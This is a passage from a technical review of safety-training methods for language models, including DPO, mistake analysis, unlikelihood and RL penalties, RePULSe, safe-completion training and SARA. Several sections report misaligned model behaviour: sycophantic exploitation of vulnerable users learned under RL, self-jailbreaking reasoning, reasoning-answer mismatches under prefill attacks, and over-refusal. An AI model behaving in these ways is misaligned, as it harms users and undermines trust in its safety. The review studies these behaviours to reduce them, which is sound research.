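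The 13% increase applies to each token, so the probability of a correct token rose from about 3.8% to 4.3%. A complete password became about seven times more likely, but its probability was still around one in 10²². Roger measured the effect at its peak during the last stage. The effect appeared only in some models and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords were held out. It also depended on the two cue words and on freezing half of the network.

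Roger calls this a worst-case toy setting, and we can't estimate from such a small model how often a modern chatbot would leak penalised text. The experiment does show that a model can store information from a penalty and use it in another context. Larger models can memorise more, but they may also separate the two contexts better, so the effect could grow or shrink with size. Most harmful answers used in safety training come from a model's existing knowledge, so penalising them adds little new information. The risk is greater for text the model has never seen, such as a private address or an unpublished attack method. Developers would do better to leave such text out of the dataset.

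### Replications and fixes in 2025 and 2026

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They also tested logits-SAM, which temporarily shifts the model's output layer in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original model. This favours solutions where small parameter changes increase the loss only slightly, and it adds only 2% to 3% to training time. The table shows the refusal rates.

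| Training | Training requests | Held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO after CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

DPO again reduced refusals, but by only 3.5 points on the training requests, compared with nearly 26 in the original experiment. The CHES filter also worked while keeping half of the pairs, although Razin and colleagues had found that more than 15% was too many. Luo and colleagues may have trained more gently. The percentages are consistent with 370 training requests and 65 held-out ones, so the held-out drop under DPO is one refusal. The combined method gained ten refusals on the held-out requests, which is stronger evidence that it helps than the one-refusal drop is that DPO reduces refusals.

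A fall in the preferred answer's probability does not always make a model less safe. *Suan* (2026) reports that this probability fell sharply in Gemma-2 under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant designed for safety. Across the paper's experiments, the two methods were still among the best at preventing harmful replies, but they increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of other answers. The paper's own method limits how far the model can drift from the reference model, which reduced the fall in probability and avoided much of the over-refusal.

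Other fixes also reduce displacement but don't always remove it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained this way to summarise posts, preferred answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that tries small changes to the parameters and searches for those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, so displacement can't improve the score.

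The simplest fix is still to add an SFT term on the preferred answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found largely no displacement with this term, but did not test the same training without it. It also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed original DPO after correction for the number of tests, so a new loss function may matter less than the choice of pairs.

### What to log during training

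Developers should log the average log-probabilities of the safe and harmful answers separately, on held-out requests as well as training ones. The gap between them widens in all three of these cases:

| Safe answer | Harmful answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The intended result |
| Falls | Falls faster | Displacement: other answers are gaining probability |
| Rises | Rises more slowly | The harmful answer is more likely than before training |

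Two more curves help locate the lost probability. One is the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, which Ren and Sutherland tracked, as did Luo and colleagues. If it rises while the log-probabilities of the safe and harmful answers both fall, squeezing is a likely cause. The other is the log-probability of paraphrases of each answer. If paraphrases of the harmful answer hold steady or rise while the original falls, the penalty is changing the model's wording but leaving the harmful content available. Ren and Sutherland recorded their curves every 25 updates during SFT, often enough to see a rise that later reversed.

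These curves cover only the answers that the developer thought to include, and Wang and colleagues point out that the curves can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the preferred answers. So the developer also needs to sample fresh replies regularly and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In the Llama experiment, the share of refusals dropped by more than half even though the loss kept falling as it should.

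## Training a model to criticise harmful answers

Penalising a harmful answer lowers its probability, but some of that probability can move to another harmful answer. Mistake analysis instead uses SFT to train the model on explanations of what is wrong with harmful answers. It doesn't reverse the loss, and it neither trains the model to produce the harmful tokens nor penalises them, so training can't collapse in the way that gradient ascent does. However, it trains the model to criticise harmful answers, so any effect on the model's own answers is indirect.

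### Whether judging is easier than answering

The method assumes that a model can recognise a harmful answer more easily than it can avoid writing one. Chen and colleagues take this idea from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which compares it to the computer science principle that checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

Saunders and colleagues trained models both to do a task and to criticise answers to it. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, and four others were artificial, such as adding six-digit numbers. To compare the two skills, they had a model write two answers and picked the one the same model rated less likely to contain a flaw. They then measured how much better it was than an answer picked at random. The picked answer was better on every task the models could do at all. The result is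 modest because it only requires the model's ratings to be better than guesses.

Saunders and colleagues also picked answers by the severity of the model's written criticisms, counting only criticisms that a person or a checking program accepted as valid. This worked less well than using the model's plain ratings for summaries and logic puzzles, so the models could detect flaws that they did not describe. It worked better for addition and reading comprehension. They conclude that the gaps between these skills depend on the task. On other tasks, language models have not been consistently better at choosing among their own answers than at giving a good answer the first time.

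Chen and colleagues tested the idea on harmful requests. Alpaca, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 each answered 500 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and then assessed the safety of their own answers. GPT-4 rated both the answers and the assessments from 1 to 10, and people checked the ratings. All three models scored higher for their assessments. GPT-3, for example, averaged 8.3 for assessments and 7.5 for answers.

A rating of 8 for an assessment does not mean the same thing as a rating of 8 for an answer. In some of the paper's examples, assessments were evidently rated on something other than whether they were correct. GPT-3 answered one request with an insult, which scored 1, but its assessment that the insult was not harmful scored 6. GPT-3.5 declined to answer a question about killing a climbing companion and urged the user to seek support. That reply scored 2, while an assessment saying that it seemed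 to encourage harm scored 6.

The paper's appendix tests this more directly. When Chen and colleagues asked untrained Alpaca to label answers as harmful or harmless, it was right 54.5% of the time, little better than chance. It was much better at explaining the harm when the prompt mentioned that there might be some. In one example, an answer disclosed a private person's home address. Without the hint, Alpaca wrote only that the answer was correct, but with it, Alpaca explained that publishing the address could put the person in danger. The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that a weak model can explain a fault that someone has already pointed out.

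### The four steps of mistake analysis

Mistake analysis uses this narrower ability to produce its training data:

1. The developer adds words to harmful requests that induce the model to answer harmfully, or takes harmful answers from a dataset.
2. The developer shows the model each request with its harmful answer and asks why the answer is potentially harmful, unethical or offensive. The model writes an explanation.
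3. The developer replaces that question with a neutral instruction to analyse the quality of the answer, and runs SFT on the explanation.
4. When the trained model answers real requests, the developer adds a reminder that the answer should be harmless, ethical and inoffensive.

In the Alpaca experiment, the training data also included 10,260 harmful requests with safe answers and Alpaca's original general examples. These examples continue to train the model to answer requests. Training on critiques alone can change the format of a model's ordinary output and weaken its general abilities.

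If the hint stayed in the input at step 3, the model could learn to describe harm whenever an instruction mentioned it, without examining the answer. With the hint removed, the model has only the request and the answer to use. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on harmful answers from the dataset. The trained model replied harmlessly to 67.4% of test requests when they kept the hint and 71.0% when they removed it.

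Even with the hint removed, a model could reduce its loss by learning to call any answer harmful, because all the explanations are about harmful answers. Explanations of why some answers are acceptable would counter this, but the method doesn't include them.

### Results for Alpaca

Chen and colleagues compared mistake analysis with four other methods, using Alpaca-7B and 1,523 harmful test requests. The first was SFT on the safe answers. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that score well under models of human preference. The third was critique and revision, from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers and is then trained on the rewritten versions. The fourth, from *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), trains a model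 on good and bad answers together with feedback on them. GPT-4 judged the replies, and people verified its judgments.

| Training | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| SFT on safe answers | 63.0% |
| Critique and revision | 62.6% |
| RLHF | 64.1% |
| Chain of Hindsight | 64.7% |
| Mistake analysis, Alpaca's explanations written without the hint | 63.3% |
| Mistake analysis, Alpaca's explanations written with the hint | 72.4% |
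| Mistake analysis, GPT-3.5's explanations | 74.1% |

Mistake analysis with Alpaca's own explanations gave about 143 more harmless replies than SFT, far too many to be chance. The resulting model's average helpfulness on 805 ordinary requests was 6.38 out of 10, compared with 6.27 for SFT, so it had not become safer by refusing everything. It could still have become more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which are rare among ordinary requests.

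Nearly all of the gain comes from the quality of the criticism. When Alpaca wrote its explanations without the hint, mistake analysis produced only about five more harmless replies than SFT. Many of those explanations probably approved of the harmful answers, as in the home address example. Using explanations from GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, instead of Alpaca's own produced about 26 more harmless replies, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. So the hint in step 2 mattered much more than the strength of the model writing the explanations.

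The comparison with SFT may overstate the benefit of mistake analysis. The SFT model's rate of 63.0% is low for a model trained on more than 10,000 safe answers, and in the paper's examples it still gives detailed help with crimes. One possible reason is that some of the "safe" answers were unsafe. In an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF, nearly half of the pairs consisted of two unsafe answers. Chen and colleagues cleaned the data but don't explain how. If many harmful answers remained among the SFT targets, the explanations may have helped partly by offsetting them, and cleaner safe answers might have had a similar effect.

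Neither the paper nor its appendix states whether the other methods also received the reminder in step 4 when answering. If they did not, the table compares models that were asked to be harmless with models that were not. The two versions that use Alpaca's explanations presumably both received the reminder, so something else probably caused the 9.1-point difference between them. The version with poor explanations also did no better than SFT, so the reminder doesn't seem to explain much by itself, although the poor explanations could have cancelled its benefit. Testing the SFT model with the reminder would have settled the question.

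### Results for ChatGLM

The second experiment used the safety-trained ChatGLM-6B and requests with misleading instructions. Chen and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe answers to 500 such requests for training and tested the models on another 136.

| Training | Harmless replies | Out of 136 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 93 |
| SFT on safe answers | 77.2% | 105 |
| Critique and revision | 78.7% | 107 |
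| Chain of Hindsight | 82.4% | 112 |
| Mistake analysis | 85.3% | 116 |

The gain of 8.1 points over SFT amounts to 11 requests. If the two results came from independent samples, equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve. The lead over Chain of Hindsight is four requests, too few to rank the methods. Several of the printed test requests are only to repeat a gloomy or foolish sentence, so the test has more to do with conflicting instructions than with dangerous information.

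On the full set of 1,915 safety requests, ChatGLM was already harmless 95.3% of the time. Mistake analysis raised this to 96.1%, while SFT lowered it to 94.8%. ChatGLM had little room to improve, and the same will be true of most models with recent safety training.

### The Bayesian argument

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why better criticism should produce better answers. Let X be a request, Y an answer and T a label that is either "harmful" or "harmless". Bayes' theorem gives

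p(T | Y, X) = p(Y | X, T) · p(X | T) · p(T) / [p(Y | X) · p(X)].

The left side is the model's ability to judge an answer. The first term on the right is the probability of writing an answer when the label is given in advance. Chen and colleagues assume that X is independent of T, because users send arbitrary requests, so p(X | T) equals p(X) and the two cancel. They treat p(T) as a constant and assume that p(Y | X) stays roughly the same during training. This leaves p(T | Y, X) proportional to p(Y | X, T). On this view, training the model to judge answers also changes what it writes when the reminder sets T to "harmless".

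The independence assumption is false. Untrained Alpaca gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the harmful test requests, and it would presumably give almost none to requests for recipes. However, the argument can do without it. Rearranging Bayes' theorem with no assumption about X gives

p(Y | X, T) = p(Y | X) · p(T | Y, X) / p(T | X).

The term p(T | X) varies between requests but is the same for every answer to a given request, so it does not affect which of those answers become more likely.

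Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability 0.60 and a refusal with probability 0.40. If it rates each of them as harmless with probability 0.5, adding a reminder to answer harmlessly changes nothing. If training leads it to rate the harmful answer as harmless with probability 0.1 and the refusal with probability 0.9, the formula gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14, with the reminder, but still 0.60 without it. By this argument, the improvement depends on the reminder, but Chen and colleagues report no test without it.

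A larger problem is that Bayes' theorem describes a single consistent set of probabilities, and a language model's probabilities may not be consistent. The model starts from different inputs when it judges an answer than when it writes one. The SFT loss on explanations trains the model to judge answers, but it doesn't force the model to write answers that agree with those judgements. The assumption about p(Y | X) is also questionable, because the same training run includes SFT on safe answers, which is meant to change p(Y | X).

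As evidence for the argument, Chen and colleagues report that mistake analysis raised Alpaca's accuracy at labelling answers from 54.5% to 72.6%. This shows that judging and answering improved in the same training run, but not that one caused the other. SFT on safe answers raised the share of harmless replies by 10.5 points but labelling accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a model can learn to write safer answers without getting much better at judging them. The 72.6% may also be less impressive than it looks, because a model that called every answer harmful would score about 66% if the test set had the same mix as the early release of PKU-SafeRLHF.

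A simpler possible reason for the gain is that the explanations worked as additional safe answers. SFT on one text raises the probability of similar texts, and the explanations contain many sentences about why an act is illegal or dangerous. In the paper's examples, the trained model usually replies to a harmful request by pointing out that the act is a crime. A developer could test this possibility by training on explanations of why a request is harmful, with no harmful answer in the input. If that worked equally well, the harmful answers would be unnecessary.

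### Criticism as a way to write safe answers

*Constitutional AI* uses criticism to help produce safe answers in its supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of 16 written principles, and rewrites it. It repeats this with randomly chosen principles until there are four rewritten versions. Bai and colleagues did this for nearly 183,000 requests, about 42,500 written by people and the rest by a model. They then ran SFT on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful replies to ordinary requests.

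The final model's training targets include only safe text, not the harmful drafts or the criticisms of them. People who compared the models' replies found this model less harmful than one trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. Bai and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

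They also tested whether the criticism was needed by asking models to rewrite their answers without it. A model of human preferences about harm scored the results, and criticism improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. A bad criticism does limited damage in this method because the developer discards it, whereas in mistake analysis the criticism is the training target, so the model also learns any errors in it.

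Saunders and colleagues found the opposite pattern with model size. Only their large models could improve their own summaries, with or without criticism. For these models, criticism beat direct rewriting only when the model wrote several criticisms and kept the one it rated most helpful. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, because a model can make a harmful answer safer by deleting most of it but has to reread the passage to correct a summary.

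In Chen and colleagues' experiments, critique and revision did no better than SFT for Alpaca and gave only two more harmless replies for ChatGLM. The Alpaca result is unsurprising, since the method depends on the model being able to write a safe answer when asked.

### Chain of Hindsight

Chain of Hindsight puts the feedback in the input and the answer in the target. The model learns to write a good or bad answer depending on the feedback, and the developer asks for good answers when the model is in use. In the notation of the Bayesian argument, this trains p(Y | X, T) directly for both values of T, whereas mistake analysis is meant to change it by training p(T | Y, X).

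The direct route is dangerous because it uses harmful answers as SFT targets. The feedback placed before these answers is supposed to teach the model to give them only after such feedback, but the model's parameters are shared across contexts, so it could learn to give them elsewhere too. A user could also imitate the feedback to get a harmful answer. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) similarly object that the approach trains the model to produce unsatisfactory answers. They adapted it to written criticism and applied it to Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, whose win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model fell from 81.1% to 36.7%.

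In the same comparison, a method that Xu, Cai and colleagues call forward prediction, for which they cite the mistake analysis paper, did even worse, at 33.2%. However, their version runs SFT on both the flawed answer and the criticism, while mistake analysis trains only on the criticism. The result is therefore evidence against training a model to imitate flawed answers, but little evidence about mistake analysis.

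### Using criticism to find the tokens to penalise

The unlikelihood loss is crude when it penalises every word of an answer. Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), the method that Xu, Cai and colleagues propose, uses a written criticism to choose which tokens to penalise. For each flawed answer:

1. The software gives the model the request and the real criticism, asks for an answer that fits the criticism, and records the probability of each token in the flawed answer.
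2. It repeats this with the criticism replaced by false praise.
3. It flags every token whose probability with the criticism is more than λ times its probability with the praise, where λ is 1.1 or 1.2.
4. It applies the unlikelihood loss to the flagged tokens and the SFT loss to the others. Both losses use the probabilities the model gives when it sees only the request.

In the paper's example, the answer is "a former American football player" and the criticism is that it lacks a capital letter. The token "a" has a probability of 0.82 with the criticism and 0.03 with the praise, so CUT flags it. The marker that ends the answer has probabilities of 0.89 and 0.85, a ratio of about 1.05, which is below the threshold λ, so CUT does not flag it. CUT also multiplies each penalty by a weight that increases with the token's probability under the criticism.

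A second part of the loss trains the model to write the flawed answer when the input contains the real criticism. This resembles Chain of Hindsight and preserves the contrast that step 3 depends on.

Xu, Cai and colleagues trained two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on 1,317 criticised answers to general questions. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates and the TruthfulQA scores.

| Model | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after CUT | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after CUT |
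|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.9% | 61.1% | 36.3% | 49.3% |
| Chat model | 81.1% | 90.7% | 45.4% | 52.6% |

The best competing method brought the base model to a win rate of only 10.2% on AlpacaEval. CUT also worked on new answers from the chat model. GPT-4 criticised 1,000 of them in each round, and the win rate reached 91.7% after four rounds before falling to 90.7% in the fifth.

Choosing which tokens to penalise was essential, because training did not converge when Xu, Cai and colleagues penalised every token of the flawed answers. PT-ALIGN penalises nearly every token of a harmful answer without this problem, but it also trains on a safe answer to the same request, whereas the 1,317 general examples for CUT contain no good answers. The lack of good answers can't be the whole explanation, because training also failed on a set of summaries that included some.

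Like mistake analysis, CUT depends on good criticism. The criticisms in an existing dataset worked poorely because they tended to praise the answers, so Xu, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones. With 1,000 requests, CUT beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 37.5 points for the base model and 23.0 for the chat model. The researchers also trained the 13-billion-parameter model to write criticisms itself. With 3,000 training examples it was of little use as a critic, but with 5,000 it raised the chat model's win rate by 4.2 points. Adding harder examples about mathematics and reasoning made the critic worse. In one criticism, it rejected the answer 100 and then gave 100 as the correct answer.

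None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and CUT would need changes before a developer could use it to teach a model to refuse them. A factual error or a missing capital letter affects only a few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer worth imitating, whereas an answer that helps with a crime is harmful as a whole. CUT would flag some of that answer's tokens and run SFT on the others, which would make much of the harmful text more likely. The second part of the loss would also train the model to write harmful answers when given a description of the harm. A safer version would drop both SFT terms for harmful answers and train on a refusal instead.

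### Criticism in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps include a judgment of the request, that judgment is already in the text when the model begins its answer. This removes one weakness of the Bayesian argument, which depended on better judgment in one context carrying over to writing in another. The model also has less need for a reminder, because it can write its own.

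*RAPO* (2026) describes safe reasoning as a series of pairs, each containing a concept in the request and a judgment about its safety. A model that makes too few valid judgments may still comply with a harmful request, and a one-sentence judgment is unreliable when an attacker has disguised the request.

Reasoning can also make a model's judgment worse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, models sometimes complied with harmful requests despite their safety training, without any attack, because their reasoning made the requests seem less harmful. A small amount of training on safety reasoning was an effective remedy and preserved their reasoning ability. This supports the idea that training a model's judgment affects its answers, but the models here judged the request, before any harmful answer existed.

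*ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a hint much as mistake analysis does. It instructs a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and uses the resulting safety reasoning as training data, along with the model's normal replies to harmless requests. The model is capable of this reasoning but does not reliably produce it without the instruction. Again, no harmful answer is involved. *Self-ReSET* (2026) comes closer to using harmful material, since it aims to teach models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning.

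Chen and colleagues measured a 9.4-point gain over SFT on Alpaca, but whether newer models would show a similar gain is unclear. They already refuse most plain requests, so any gain would have to appear on disguised ones, where the best evidence for mistake analysis is 11 replies from ChatGLM. Almost all of the gain on Alpaca also came from the hint that an answer was harmful, which a stronger model should need less.

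Research on criticism has moved towards making criticisms more accurate. Lan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, warn that SFT on critiques from a single model such as GPT-4 passes that model's errors on to the trained one, and they combine feedback from several models instead. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, in *Critique-Coder*, use reinforcement learning to train a model to criticise solutions to programming problems, with a reward that depends only on whether its final verdict is correct. Applying this method to safety would require harmless answers as well as harmful ones, since a model that saw only harmful answers could earn the full reward by judging every answer harmful.

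## Penalties during reinforcement learning

Most of the methods described so far use harmful answers from a dataset that the developer prepares before training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new answers throughout training, and a reward model or a checking program gives each one a numerical reward. A low reward acts as a penalty by making the answer less likely. The penalties therefore apply to the model's current behaviour, but harmful answers that the model rarely gives are hard to penalise.

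### How a negative reward works

REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, samples an answer and subtracts a baseline, typically the average reward for that request, from the answer's reward. It then multiplies the SFT gradient for the answer by the difference. A positive difference gives an SFT step on the model's own answer, while a negative one gives a step of gradient ascent on the SFT loss. An answer can therefore lose probability even when its reward is above zero, if other answers to the same request score higher on average.

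Suppose a harmful answer has probability p and a reward of −1, all other answers have a reward of 0, and there is no baseline. With a learning rate of 1, the harmful answer's score falls by 1 − p each time the model samples it. The model samples it with probability p, so the score falls by p(1 − p) per sample on average. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline changes the individual steps but not this average.

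| Probability of the harmful answer | Push when the model samples it | Average push per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | almost 1 | 0.000001 |

For rare answers, the penalty produces almost the same average update as the unlikelihood loss, but in occasional large steps. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million and the model writes 100,000 answers to the request during training, that answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

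RL has an advantage over penalising a fixed answer because it scores whatever the model writes. In the earlier four-token example, compliant answers that begin with "Here" also get a low reward, so "Here" no longer gains from the penalty on "Sure". The average push on each token is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If "Sure" and "Here" both lead to a reward of −1 and the other two tokens to 0, "Sure" gets an average push of −0.09 and "Here" −0.04, while "I" gets +0.09 and "Sorry" +0.04. The squeezing effect is also less of a danger, since it comes from penalising very improbable text, which the model rarely samples.

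### Searching for answers with low rewards

A developer can keep rare harmful answers in training by looking for them deliberately. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to do this. Their method, RePULSe, combines four operations:

1. The main model answers a set of requests, and REINFORCE updates it in the usual way.
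2. The second model writes its own answers to the requests. The software weights these answers to approximate a target distribution, in which each answer's share is proportional to its probability under the main model times e^(−kr), where r is its reward and k is a positive constant.
3. The main model takes a gradient ascent step on the weighted answers.
4. The software trains the second model to match the target distribution more closely.

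Suppose the main model refuses with probability 0.99, for a reward of 5, and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.01, for a reward of −5. With k = 1, the harmful answer makes up 99.6% of the target distribution. If the main model gave that answer with a probability of only one in a million, it would still make up about 2% of the target. Because the target also depends on the main model's probabilities, the search concentrates on bad answers that the model might give. The second model's training loss also encourages it to produce many kinds of bad answer instead of just one.

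Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens. These limits let them calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Under standard RL, this probability fell quickly and then almost stopped falling, as the p(1 − p) formula predicts. Under RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same.

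They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial requests. For the smaller model, answers could be up to 20 tokens long, rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, and an output counted as bad if its reward fell below −5. For the larger model, answers could be up to 100 tokens long, rewards ranged from about −10 to 10, and the threshold was −7. On new requests, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although for the smaller model it did so only where bad outputs were already rare. Replacing the second model's samples with the main model's own gave worse results, which supports the idea that the search matters.

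RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a request, but the evidence is weak because the test used only ten requests. The main results are stronger, with five to ten training runs per setting. However, the same reward model was used both to train the models and to classify their outputs as bad, so any harmful answers it misclassified would have been neither penalised nor counted.

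RePULSe takes roughly twice as much computation per step. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still did better than the other methods when training was close to finished. When they weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, which slowed convergence, RePULSe did worse than standard RL with twice as many updates. They also expect the search for bad answers to be harder in a well-trained model, because the second model would see few of them to learn from. If the search succeeds, the developer has a second model that specialises in bad answers and must keep it secure.

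### How safety training limits later sampling

Changing the reward for a harmful answer from −1 to +1 reverses the direction of the average update but keeps its size the same. If a flawed reward favours harmful behaviour, training can reinforce only the harmful answers the model samples, so earlier safety training may protect a model during later RL by making those answers too rare to reinforce.

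Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In on-policy RL, a model trains only on answers it has just generated. The models talked to simulated users in three settings: a life coach discussing problems such as substance use, a general chatbot asked for advice about risky behaviour, and a chatbot discussing politics. Another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be, and this prediction was the reward. Half of the users were easy to please with harmful encouragement or political agreement. Good, safe answers could also earn high rewards.

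In the life-coach setting, two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no chat or safety training, learned to exploit the vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models. Chat models with 7 billion parameters exploited them little. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. That is plausible, but chat models have also learned to follow instructions, which could make them follow the life-coach role more closely.

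The protection depended on the setting. Larger chat models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as life coaches (rank correlation with size of −0.84), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). When Eshuijs and colleagues described the general chatbot as a therapist, the link between size and greater exploitation disappeared. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit cue for caution, but they are also better at noticing from a user's writing style that the user wants approval.

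A model's behaviour before RL was a poor guide to what it would learn. Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting vulnerable users more than the smaller models did. This may be partly because the behaviour was too rare at first to measure. A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 answers. Each run included about 1,500 answers to vulnerable users, so the same behaviour would be expected to appear once or twice and could then be reinforced.

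Eshuijs and colleagues argue that training on answers from outside the model, or on the most extreme answers from a large pool, bypasses this protection. Their argument follows from how the protection works, but they trained only with on-policy RL and did not compare it directly with the alternatives.

### Scoring the harm in the answer

A reward also has to distinguish harmful answers from answers to requests that merely sound suspicious. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse, which made the model sensitive to how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

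Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the content of the answer. The model first learns, through supervised fine-tuning, to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety, s, and another scores helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s, so a detailed harmful answer with s = 0 gets zero reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can score well if it gives reasons and suggests something useful.

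Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s makes the penalty proportional to the harm, but it does not make safety an absolute limit. A very helpful answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, while a perfectly safe refusal with h = 0.6 gets only 0.6. Which answer gets the higher reward therefore depends on how severely the safety model scores borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The table shows how human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated replies to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour.

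| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence, and its clearest result is the gain in helpfulness. In automatic grading of answers to about 9,000 requests, safe-completion training also made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety similar on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. For malicious requests, helpfulness among safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

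The remaining failures were also less serious. In the controlled comparison, people rated a third fewer replies as clearly unsafe. On 620 biology requests, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe on these requests, so some of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage over o3 in biology may come from other improvements.

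Both versions in the controlled comparison had safety training with RL, so the experiment shows that what the reward measures matters, but not how much a penalty adds to training on safe answers. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 2025 system card describes a preference for answers that follow policy and are more helpful.

### Rewarding early recognition of harm

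A reward that depends only on a reasoning model's final answer puts little direct pressure on the reasoning before it. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* that models sometimes reasoned towards helping with a harmful request and then refused it. They call this deceptive safety alignment, though their measure detects a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, in either direction, not an intention to deceive. In one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the mismatch rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 2.6% to 33.2% when an attacker supplied the opening words of the reasoning.

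Their method, SARA, rewards the model for recognising harm early. A judge model finds the first sentence in the reasoning that both identifies the harmful intent and uses it to refuse, stop or redirect. If k sentences come before it and the reasoning has N sentences in total, the awareness score is 1 − k/N. The score is 0 if no sentence qualifies. The reward for a harmful request is

½ × (reasoning safety × awareness) + ½ × answer safety,

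where the two safety scores come from another model and range from 0 to 1. If the first qualifying sentence is the fifth of 20, the awareness score is 0.8. A model that refuses safely but never recognises the harm can get at most 0.5. SARA then compares each reply's reward with the average for several replies to the same request, so a safe refusal with poor reasoning can still lose probability.

Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse. For the DeepSeek model, the table compares SARA with RECAP, an RL method that rewards only the safety of the final answer.

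| | Original | RECAP | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognises harm, under attack | 53.4% | 57.8% | 75.1% |
| Safe answers, under attack | 87.9% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| Safe answers, no supplied reasoning | 79.8% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful | 67.6% | 67.0% | 91.2% |

SARA improved the reasoning, but without supplied reasoning it gave unsafe answers to 23 of 500 requests, compared with 6 for RECAP. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded awareness alone, the share of safe answers fell to 87.4%, so the reward for safe answers was still necessary. The large gain in helpfulness did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter model, where SARA scored 96.8% and RECAP 99.6%.

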